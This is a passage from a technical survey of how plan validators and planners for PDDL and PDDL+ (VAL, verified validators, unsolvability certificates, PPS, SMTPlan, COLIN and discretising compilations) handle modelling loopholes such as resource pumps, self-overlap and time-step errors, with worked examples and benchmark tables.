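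Abdulaziz and Koller's program computes with exact fractions and requires only non-zero separation, so it needs no tolerance. They present this as an improvement on Fox and Long, who thought a tolerance unavoidable. It is an improvement for the models the program accepts, but Fox and Long's example needs an action at time √2. Such a time arises from continuously changing numbers, which these models don't contain.

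Abdulaziz and Koller compared the two validators on plans that two planners had produced for models from the 2014 competition. VAL was always faster, but the verified program never needed more than a second, and both gave the same verdict on every plan. The comparison found no faults in VAL, although they point out that VAL rejects otherwise valid plans if its tolerance is too large. Agreement on competition plans is also weak evidence of how the validators handle loopholes, since few of those plans are likely to use one.

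The work exposed places where the language was unclear or needlessly complicated. For example, PDDL lets a modeller declare that an object has "either" of several types, but people disagree about which actions may then use it. Abdulaziz and Koller also found that invariants can be checked at any moment between consecutive happenings, not just halfway.

Their printed definition contains an error that would itself be a loophole. It tests an invariant just before each happening strictly inside the action, but not just before the action ends. Suppose a crane loads a truck from time 1 to 6, which requires the truck to be there throughout, and the truck drives away at 3. The only test comes just before 3, when the truck is still there, so the plan would be valid. The program's algorithm does check the invariant between the last such happening and the action's end. The error is probably only in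 the printed text, because the proof would otherwise have failed.

The definition has no rule against self-overlap, which has a strange consequence. Let dough and bread be facts. The start of "bake" needs dough and removes it, the end adds bread, and baking takes between 30 and 50 minutes. The start of "serve" needs bread and removes it. There is one piece of dough and there are two hungry customers:

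```
 1.0: (bake oven) [40.0]
 1.0: (bake oven) [41.0]
41.2: (serve ann) [0.2]
42.2: (serve bob) [0.2]
```

In Abdulaziz and Koller's definition, the start of an action doesn't include its duration, so the two simultaneous starts merge and use the dough once. The ends, at 41 and 42, each add bread. Ann eats the first loaf before the second appears. Taken literally, the definition makes this plan valid, and the proof guarantees that the program accepts every plan that is valid under the definition.

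### Certificates that no plan exists

A plan shows that a problem has a solution, but if a planner finds no plan, the problem may still be solvable. *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* describes a system that provides evidence that a problem is unsolvable. In one of the paper's examples, a person with one free hand must mend three broken fuses by the light of a match that burns for 5 seconds. Each fuse takes 2 seconds to mend, so the repairs need 6 seconds of light and no plan exists.

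A verified program translates the problem into timed automata. A fast but unverified tool then searches them and produces a certificate, which another verified program checks. A bug in the search tool may prevent it from producing a certificate, but cannot make the checker accept a false one.

The translation is used to certify that a problem is unsolvable, so it may allow invalid plans but must not exclude valid ones. It tests numeric invariants only at the start and end of an action, so the automata accept a run in which an energy level drops below its limit mid-action and then recovers. If the translated problem has no solution, neither does the original. However, the system cannot certify some unsolvable problems, because their translations have solutions.

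The definition of a valid plan builds on Abdulaziz and Koller's, with three relevant changes. It includes the state just before an action's end in the invariant test. It treats two simultaneous increases of the same number as mutually exclusive, although Fox and Long allow them. It also forbids an action from overlapping with itself, because of the complexity results by Gigante and colleagues.

A certificate therefore means that no plan *without self-overlap* exists. Under this rule, the baker can bake only once with one piece of dough, so the problem of feeding Ann and Bob is unsolvable. The 2022 validator accepts a plan for the same problem, but both programs can be correct because they use different definitions of a plan.

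### Simulation in ticks

*PPS* (Scala, Percassi and Vallati, 2026) presents a simulator for PDDL+ that advances time in steps of δ. The user supplies the model, the plan and δ, which defaults to 1. The simulator applies the processes, events and planned actions in turn, stops if an action's precondition fails, and can print the state at every step. If the plan misses the goal, the simulator lists the unsatisfied parts and estimates how far away the goal is.

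Every plan must state when it ends, and PPS tests the goal at that time, so it doesn't need a last event. A thermostat may switch forever, but only finitely many steps come before the plan ends. Advancing in ticks also prevents the bouncing-ball trick, provided the plan ends after the fire.

The result can depend on the time step δ. Suppose somebody throws a ball upwards from the floor at speed 10, with gravity at 10. A lamp hangs at a height of 8. In continuous time the ball rises to 5 and misses the lamp. At δ = 1, the usual discrete rule puts the ball at a height of 10 after the first step, and the lamp breaks. At δ = 0.1 the ball rises only to 5.5. Scala and colleagues recommend PPS for checking a plan at several values of δ, which would reveal such a discrepancy.

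They don't discuss endless cascades within a single step, where smaller steps wouldn't help.

### What passes because the model allows it

All these programs check a plan against a model without checking whether the model matches the world. In the exchange that doubles a stock of *a* each round, every precondition holds and the arithmetic is correct, so a validator should accept the plan.

VAL's error reports don't help with such plans either, because a plan that exploits a pump violates nothing. When a precondition fails, VAL suggests which facts or numbers would have to be different. Some planners use its reports after their search. The one in *PDDL+ Planning via Constraint Answer Set Programming* (2016), for example, uses them to identify which invariant the plan violated and when. VAL can also graph every number over time, so a person looking at the graph may still notice that a battery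 with a capacity of 80 holds 410.

The table lists what the published rules and descriptions imply for some plans from earlier sections, not the results of test runs. A dash means the program's modelling language cannot express the plan. The third column refers to the 2022 validator, and the fourth to the definition of validity behind the 2025 certificates.

| Plan | VAL | Verified validator | Certification rules | PPS |
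|---|---|---|---|---|
| match burns for 0.002, coin picked up halfway | rejected at tolerance 0.01, accepted at 0.0005 | accepted, if the model has no conditional effects | the same, but rejected if ε = 0.01 | not documented |
| truck leaves at the instant loading ends | accepted | accepted | accepted | not documented |
| three overlapping recharges | accepted by PDDL2.1's definitions; VAL's handling not documented | — | rejected | not documented |
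| two loaves from one piece of dough | not documented | accepted | rejected | not documented |
| tap closed at the instant the bath is full | accepted, unless rounding puts the flood first | — | — | not documented |
| two events that trigger each other endlessly at one instant | accepted, as each fires only once | — | — | not documented |
| ball dropped to stop the clock before the fire | undefined | — | — | rejected, if the plan ends after the fire |
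| stock doubled by repeated exchange | accepted | — | accepted | accepted |

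## How do planners keep such plans out of their search?

Planners never return some of these plans because they search under stricter rules than the language requires. A stricter rule closes a loophole and usually shrinks the search, but it also excludes acceptable plans.

### A network of time constraints

COLIN and VHPOP, a planner from the 2002 competition, build ε into the search. They keep constraints on when each action in a partial plan starts and ends, and they abandon the plan if those constraints contradict one another.

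Suppose a match burns for exactly 5 seconds, and a person with one free hand wants to make two repairs by its light. Each repair takes 2.4 seconds, needs light at its start and throughout, and occupies the hand. If repair A comes before repair B, the three actions give these constraints:

```
A starts         at least ε after the match is lit
A ends           exactly 2.4 after A starts
B starts         at least ε after A ends
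B ends           exactly 2.4 after B starts
match goes out   no earlier than B ends
match goes out   exactly 5 after the match is lit
```

The first five lines require the match to burn for at least 4.8 + 2ε seconds. With ε = 0.01, that is 4.82 seconds, so the plan fits. If each repair took 2.5 seconds, the match would have to burn for 5.02 seconds, which contradicts the last line.

A planner can find such contradictions by representing the constraints as a network. Each time point is a node, and the constraint "y is at most c later than x" is an arrow of length c from x to y. A minimum gap is an arrow of negative length in the opposite direction. The constraints contradict one another exactly when some loop has a negative total length. With repairs of 2.5 seconds, the loop from the start of the match to its end and back through both repairs has length 5 − 2.5 − ε − 2.5 − ε = −2ε.

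This excludes the same plans as ε-separation in a validator, including repairs that would exactly fill the 5 seconds. The planner and validator also have to use compatible values of ε. A planner that leaves gaps of 0.001 can return plans that VAL rejects at its default of 0.01.

COLIN adds numeric quantities to the constraints and checks everything together with a *linear program*, a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities. In *COLIN*'s running example, a borrower saves money at a rate of 1 per year for 10 years and needs a deposit to take out a mortgage while still saving. If the borrower starts with nothing and the deposit is 5, the mortgage must start at least 5 years after the saving starts and at least ε before the saving ends. The planner doesn't have to try out possible dates, but the method requires every quantity to change at a constant rate. For a battery that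 discharges along a curve, COLIN needs a linear or stepwise approximation, and someone must then validate and refine the resulting plan.

Temporal Fast Downward, a planner by Patrick Eyerich, Robert Mattmüller and Gabriele Röger, uses a simpler rule. All starts and ends in a plan must occur at different times, whether or not they interfere. This excludes plans in which the truck drives away at the instant loading ends, which ε-separation allows. It also excludes the 5-second lift that starts and ends at the same times as a 5-second match, and any plan in which two people must act at the same instant.

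### Only one copy at a time

The borrower could also get rich by running several copies of the saving action at once. Ten overlapping copies would save 10 per year if their rates added up. The model in *COLIN* prevents this with a fact, "can save", which the action requires and makes false until it ends. The model wouldn't need this fact if the planner never let an action overlap itself, so COLIN appears to leave it to the modeller to prevent such overlaps.

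Other planners do not allow two copies of the same action to overlap. *Planning for Hybrid Systems via Satisfiability Modulo Theories* (Cashmore, Magazzeni and Zehtabi, 2020) describes SMTPlan, a PDDL+ planner that represents a durative action by its start, its end and a process, with a single variable for the process's remaining duration. Two bakes that started five minutes apart would need two such variables. The 2026 compilation into discrete PDDL+ forbids self-overlap. Neither approach can therefore produce the plan that bakes ten loaves side by side, unless the modeller numbers the places in the oven.

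### A fixed number of happenings

SMTPlan turns a planning problem into a formula whose variables are either true/false or real numbers. A solver then looks for values that make the formula true. The formula describes a plan with a fixed number of happenings, n. If the solver finds no solution, SMTPlan increases n and tries again.

Only continuous change may occur between two happenings. A value that changes along a curve can satisfy a condition at both ends of an interval and still violate it in between, so the formula also constrains the derivatives and places an extra happening where a curve turns. Events must also occur at happenings. If an event's condition holds at a happening, the formula forces the event to occur, and no action that interferes with it may share that happening. The planner therefore can't close the bath's tap at the moment of the flood, which VAL's search procedure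 appears to allow.

Each happening contains several copies of the state, called layers. The planner's actions and the first events lead from the first layer to the second, and later events lead from each layer to the next. A bound B, fixed in advance, sets the number of layers. Cashmore and colleagues point out that SMTPlan doesn't find a valid plan if the plan's cascade of events is longer than this bound. The bound excludes plans in which the two events trigger each other forever, because no value of B is large enough for them. But with B = 10 it also excludes the valid plan in which the parcel passes along a thousand conveyor belts, however many happenings the plan is allowed to have.

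The printed formulas seem to miss leftover events at the end of the plan, because they check for them only in the intervals between happenings, and no interval follows the last one. For example, with B = 1 and the three events that raise x from 0 to 1, from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3, the last happening has three layers, in which x is 0, 1 and 2. A plan could then achieve the goal "x is 2" although the third event is still due.

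Happenings must also lie at least ε apart, which limits Zeno behaviour. In the paper's example, a ball falls from a height of 10 metres and a robot has to catch it after at least one bounce. This ball loses no speed, so it bounces every 2.86 seconds and each bounce takes up one happening. The ball that loses half its speed at each bounce spends only 0.008 time units in the air between its ninth and tenth bounces. At ε = 0.01 the formula can't include both bounces, so no plan that drops the ball can continue to time 7. If the goal requires an undamaged house at time 12, dropping the ball no longer helps.

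The rule is stricter than necessary because it applies even to unrelated events. With ε = 0.01, no plan can contain both a bath overflowing at 11.000 and a kettle boiling at 11.004.

Amanda and Andrew Coles, two of COLIN's developers, published a planner in 2014 that handles processes and events without fixed time steps, as long as the processes are linear. A linear program can then determine when an event's condition becomes true. This excludes the falling ball, whose height follows a curve. According to Percassi and colleagues, the same work also translated PDDL+ into PDDL2.1 with continuous effects, but the resulting models didn't suit planners for that language.

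### A crash between two ticks

UPMurphi and DiNo instead advance time in steps of δ. Because events happen only at multiples of δ, bounce times can't converge, and the planner chooses from a limited set of times for each action. The disadvantage is that nothing happens between these times, even if it should.

Suppose the critical distance for a crash in Percassi and colleagues' overtaking example is 5 metres. One car is parked, and another, 30 metres behind it, approaches in the same lane at a constant 20 metres per second.

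| Time | Position at δ = 1 | Distance to parked car | Crash event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30 | no |
| 1 | 20 | 10 | no |
| 2 | 40 | 10 | no |

The moving car drives through the parked one. In continuous time, the cars are less than 5 metres apart from 1.25 to 1.75 seconds, so the plan fails. At δ = 0.1, the event occurs at 1.3 seconds. At this speed, only steps shorter than half a second are certain to detect the crash wherever the parked car stands.

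UPMurphi discretises the problem with a coarse step, searches for a plan and has VAL check the result in continuous time. If VAL rejects the plan, the user chooses a smaller step and the search starts again. Percassi and colleagues similarly recommend two step sizes, a large one for the search and a much smaller one for validation. Checking one plan with small steps takes little computation compared with using them to search for it.

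Validation removes false plans, but it doesn't recover plans whose actions fall between ticks. Sometimes no step size helps. If a car accelerates from rest at a rate of 1 and has to raise a flag at distances ½ and 1, it must do so at times 1 and √2, and no step size divides both evenly. Even when a suitable step size δ exists, it may be so small that the search becomes impractical.

### Events as ordinary actions

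Once time advances in ticks, a planner doesn't need special support for processes and events. Percassi and colleagues translate them into actions in a numeric planning problem that doesn't represent time. The plan then consists of the planner's own actions and added actions that let time pass.

The shorter version of the translation adds one action, which advances time by δ and has a conditional effect for every possible combination of active processes. In an example from the 2021 paper by Percassi and colleagues, two processes raise the same number, so there are three cases: only the first is active, only the second is active, or both are. With k processes there are 2ᵏ − 1 cases, so twenty cars with one process each would need 1,048,575 conditional effects.

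The longer version uses a separate action for each effect of each process. A "start" action suspends the planner's normal actions and copies all numbers so that every effect uses the old values. The effect actions then run one after another, and an "end" action returns control to the planner. For example, if a car has a speed of 10 and an acceleration of 2, its position must rise by 10 in the next step, even if its speed has already risen to 12. Twenty cars now need only 42 added actions, but every tick uses all of them.

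Events require one more action, which checks all events at once and applies those whose conditions hold. The planner has to repeat this action until no events are left to apply, at the start and after every action or tick. The chain of events that raises x from 0 to 3 uses this action four times, three times to apply the events and once more to find that none are left.

A flag records each event that has occurred in the current cascade. If a flagged event becomes applicable again, or two triggered events are mutex, the action produces an undefined state and the planner abandons that branch. This stops the endless loop between p and q at its third step. It also removes any plan whose cascade is finite but repeats an event, as in the three-digit counter.

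If the original plan has m actions and lasts T time units, and the model has E events, P processes and X numbers, the longer translation produces a plan of at most

(m + 1)(E + 1) + (T/δ) × (E + 1 + P·X + 2)

actions. The shorter translation replaces P·X + 2 by 1. For two cars over 30 ticks, the longer version needs at least 210 actions just to let time pass, and the shorter one 60.

Percassi and colleagues tested both with Metric-FF, a numeric planner from 2003, on 90 problems about rovers, cars, generators, traffic lights and a robot that handles jointed objects. Each planner had 15 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per problem.

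| Planner | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Metric-FF with the longer translation | 83 |
| ENHSP | 68 |
| Metric-FF with the shorter translation | 54 |
| DiNo | 47 |
| SMTPlan | 47 |
| UPMurphi | 33 |

The comparison isn't entirely even. SMTPlan solves the problems in continuous time, while the others used δ = 1. DiNo and SMTPlan also needed modified models in some domains. The shorter translation ran out of memory on 6 of the 10 traffic problems, which have about 34 processes on average.

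The most useful result is a test for cascades, run before translation. The program rules out one event triggering another if the first changes nothing that the second tests, or if its effects contradict the second's condition. If no event can trigger another, the translation needs only one check per tick and no flags. This raised the number of problems solved with the longer translation from 51 to 83. A modeller could use the same test to find events that might cascade by accident, though it can give false alarms.

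### Estimates that never run out of fuel

None of these restrictions stops a plan from producing resources without limit. The heuristics that guide a numeric planner can even lead it towards a pump.

A heuristic estimates how far a state is from the goal. Planners such as Metric-FF and ENHSP compute this estimate from a *relaxed* problem, in which actions never use anything up. One way to relax the problem is to replace each number with an interval that can only grow. In the exchange where "split" turns one a into two b and "convert" turns one b back into one a, suppose the initial state has one a and the goal requires 1,000 b. After one split, the interval for a is [0, 1] and the interval for b is [0, 2]. The interval for a still contains 1, so the planner can split again, and 500 splits appear to reach the goal.

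The shortest real plan has 1,997 actions. It splits and converts 998 times, gaining one b each time, and then splits once more. The estimate falls as b grows, so a planner that prioritizes states with low estimates keeps splitting and converting.

The relaxation cannot distinguish this exchange from one that yields no net gain. If converting uses up two b, the estimate is still 500, although there can never be more than two b. A search soon establishes this because it has only two states to visit. With the pump there are infinitely many states, and each round leads to a new one. If the goal also includes an impossible condition that the relaxation treats as achievable, the search may never end.

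Upper bounds make the search finite. If a and b can each be at most 100, there are at most 101 × 101 = 10,201 combinations. But bounds that the modeller writes as preconditions may not improve the estimate. The interval for b always contains 0, so in the relaxed problem the condition "b is at most 98" stays satisfied however far the interval grows. The planner has to cut off the interval at 100 to detect immediately that b cannot reach 1,000.

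A bound of 100 on b doesn't remove the pump either. A plan can still produce 100 b from one a, and the bound rules out a legitimate plan that needs to store 150 b. COLIN computes another kind of bound, the range of values that each numeric variable can have in the current state, and uses it to rule out actions. This excludes values that the model doesn't allow, so it doesn't exclude a pump's output, which the model does allow.

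### Temporal planning in discrete PDDL+

The compilation in *Compiling Temporal Numeric Planning into Discrete PDDL+* (2026) combines several of these restrictions. It turns a model with durative actions into one with instantaneous actions, processes and events, which a PDDL+ planner can solve in time steps of length δ. The model grows polynomially in size, and the plan at most doubles in length.

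Each durative action has a running flag, which prevents the action from overlapping itself, and a clock that starts at 0 and advances while the flag is on. If the duration is fixed, an event ends the action when the clock reaches that duration. Otherwise the planner chooses when to end the action, within the permitted limits.

The read, assign and increase locks prevent mutex changes at the same tick. Here a match burns for 2 time units at δ = 1, and the last column shows the lock on the fact "light". The number gc shows whether time has just advanced.

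| Time | Change | Match's clock | gc | Closed lock on "light" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | match starts to burn | 0 | 0 | assign |
| 1 | time advances | 1 | 1 | assign |
| 1 | event opens all locks | 1 | 0 | none |
| 1 | coin picked up | 1 | 0 | read |
| 2 | time advances | 2 | 1 | read |
| 2 | event opens all locks | 2 | 0 | none |
| 2 | event ends the match | 2 | 0 | assign |

The person can't pick up the coin at time 0, because reading "light" requires the assign lock to be open. At time 2 the match goes out before the planner can act, and this closes the lock again. The event that ends the match requires gc to be 0, so the locks always open before that event.

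A counter records how many actions have started but not ended, and the goal requires it to be 0. This rules out plans in which a fixed-duration action's end is blocked. If two actions must end at the same tick but their ends are mutex, the first end closes a lock that the second needs. By the next tick the second action's clock has passed its duration, so it can never end and the counter never returns to 0.

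The running flags have no locks, so if the end of one bake doesn't interfere with the start of the next, both can happen at the same tick, even though the paper's definition of a valid plan requires a gap between copies of an action.

The paper also gives a proof sketch that the compilation preserves every valid plan for some δ, but it seems to lose one kind. Suppose someone carries a bowl of soup, and an invariant requires its left and right sides to be at the same height. Two instantaneous actions each raise one side by 1. In PDDL2.1 they don't interfere, so they can occur together and the bowl stays level. In the compiled model one action comes first, and the planner must apply all triggered events before the other. Whichever side goes up first, the bowl is tilted when the invariant is checked, so the checking event marks the plan as failed.

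Micheli, Scala and Valentini compared the compilation with six temporal planners. They solved the compiled problems with ENHSP, once using a greedy search and once using a weighted A* search, which also takes into account the cost of the plan so far. Each of the four domains had 20 problems, with a limit of 30 minutes and 20 gigabytes of memory. Besides MatchCellar, the domains were MaJSP, which needs effects that occur some time after an action; T-Plant-Watering, where one agent can water plants only while another opens the tap; and T-Sailing, where a boat has to rescue people before a deadline.

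| Planner | MatchCellar | MaJSP | T-Plant-Watering | T-Sailing | Total without MaJSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENHSP, weighted A* | 12 | 19 | 16 | 20 | 48 |
| ARIES | 20 | 18 | 15 | 6 | 41 |
| ENHSP, greedy | 7 | 20 | 20 | 11 | 38 |
| OPTIC | 9 | – | 20 | 7 | 36 |
| TAMER | 7 | 20 | 12 | 3 | 22 |
| TFLAP | 20 | – | 0 | 2 | 22 |
| Patty | 4 | – | 13 | 2 | 19 |
| NextFLAP | 2 | – | 0 | 7 | 9 |

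Four planners can't handle MaJSP, so the last column excludes it. ENHSP with weighted A* still comes first, but largely because it solved all 20 T-Sailing problems, while no temporal planner solved more than 7. The researchers introduced both T-Sailing and T-Plant-Watering themselves. The results show that translating into ticks can work well for problems that mix time and numbers, while ARIES and TFLAP still do better on MatchCellar, which has no numeric part.

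### Asking for the plan nobody wants

A modeller can also use a planner to look for loopholes by replacing the real goal with a state that should be impossible. For the rover whose battery holds 80 units, the goal would be an energy level above 80. With the recharge action that Fox and Long printed, a plan with a single recharge reaches this goal and ends at 190 units.

To find a pump, the modeller can set a goal that requires more than the plan started with. If the plan starts with one a and no b, the goal is at least one of each. The planner returns "split, convert", which is much easier to understand than a plan with 1,997 actions. For the cars, the modeller can remove the overtaking action and set a goal for the rear car to get ahead without a crash. Any plan the planner finds shows that δ is too large.

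Anas Shrinah and Kerstin Eder, who work on verifying planning models, argue that a counterexample (a plan that reaches a forbidden state) should also achieve the planning goal, since a planner would never return it otherwise. A modeller can require this by adding an event that records the forbidden state in a fact, then adding that fact to the original goal.

A planner can find only the loopholes that its own rules allow. Suppose the modeller repairs the recharge action so that a single recharge always fits, but forgets that copies of the action can overlap. A planner that forbids self-overlap will report that the battery can't overflow. Three overlapping recharges would still overfill it, and another planner, or a later version of the same one, might return a plan that contains them.
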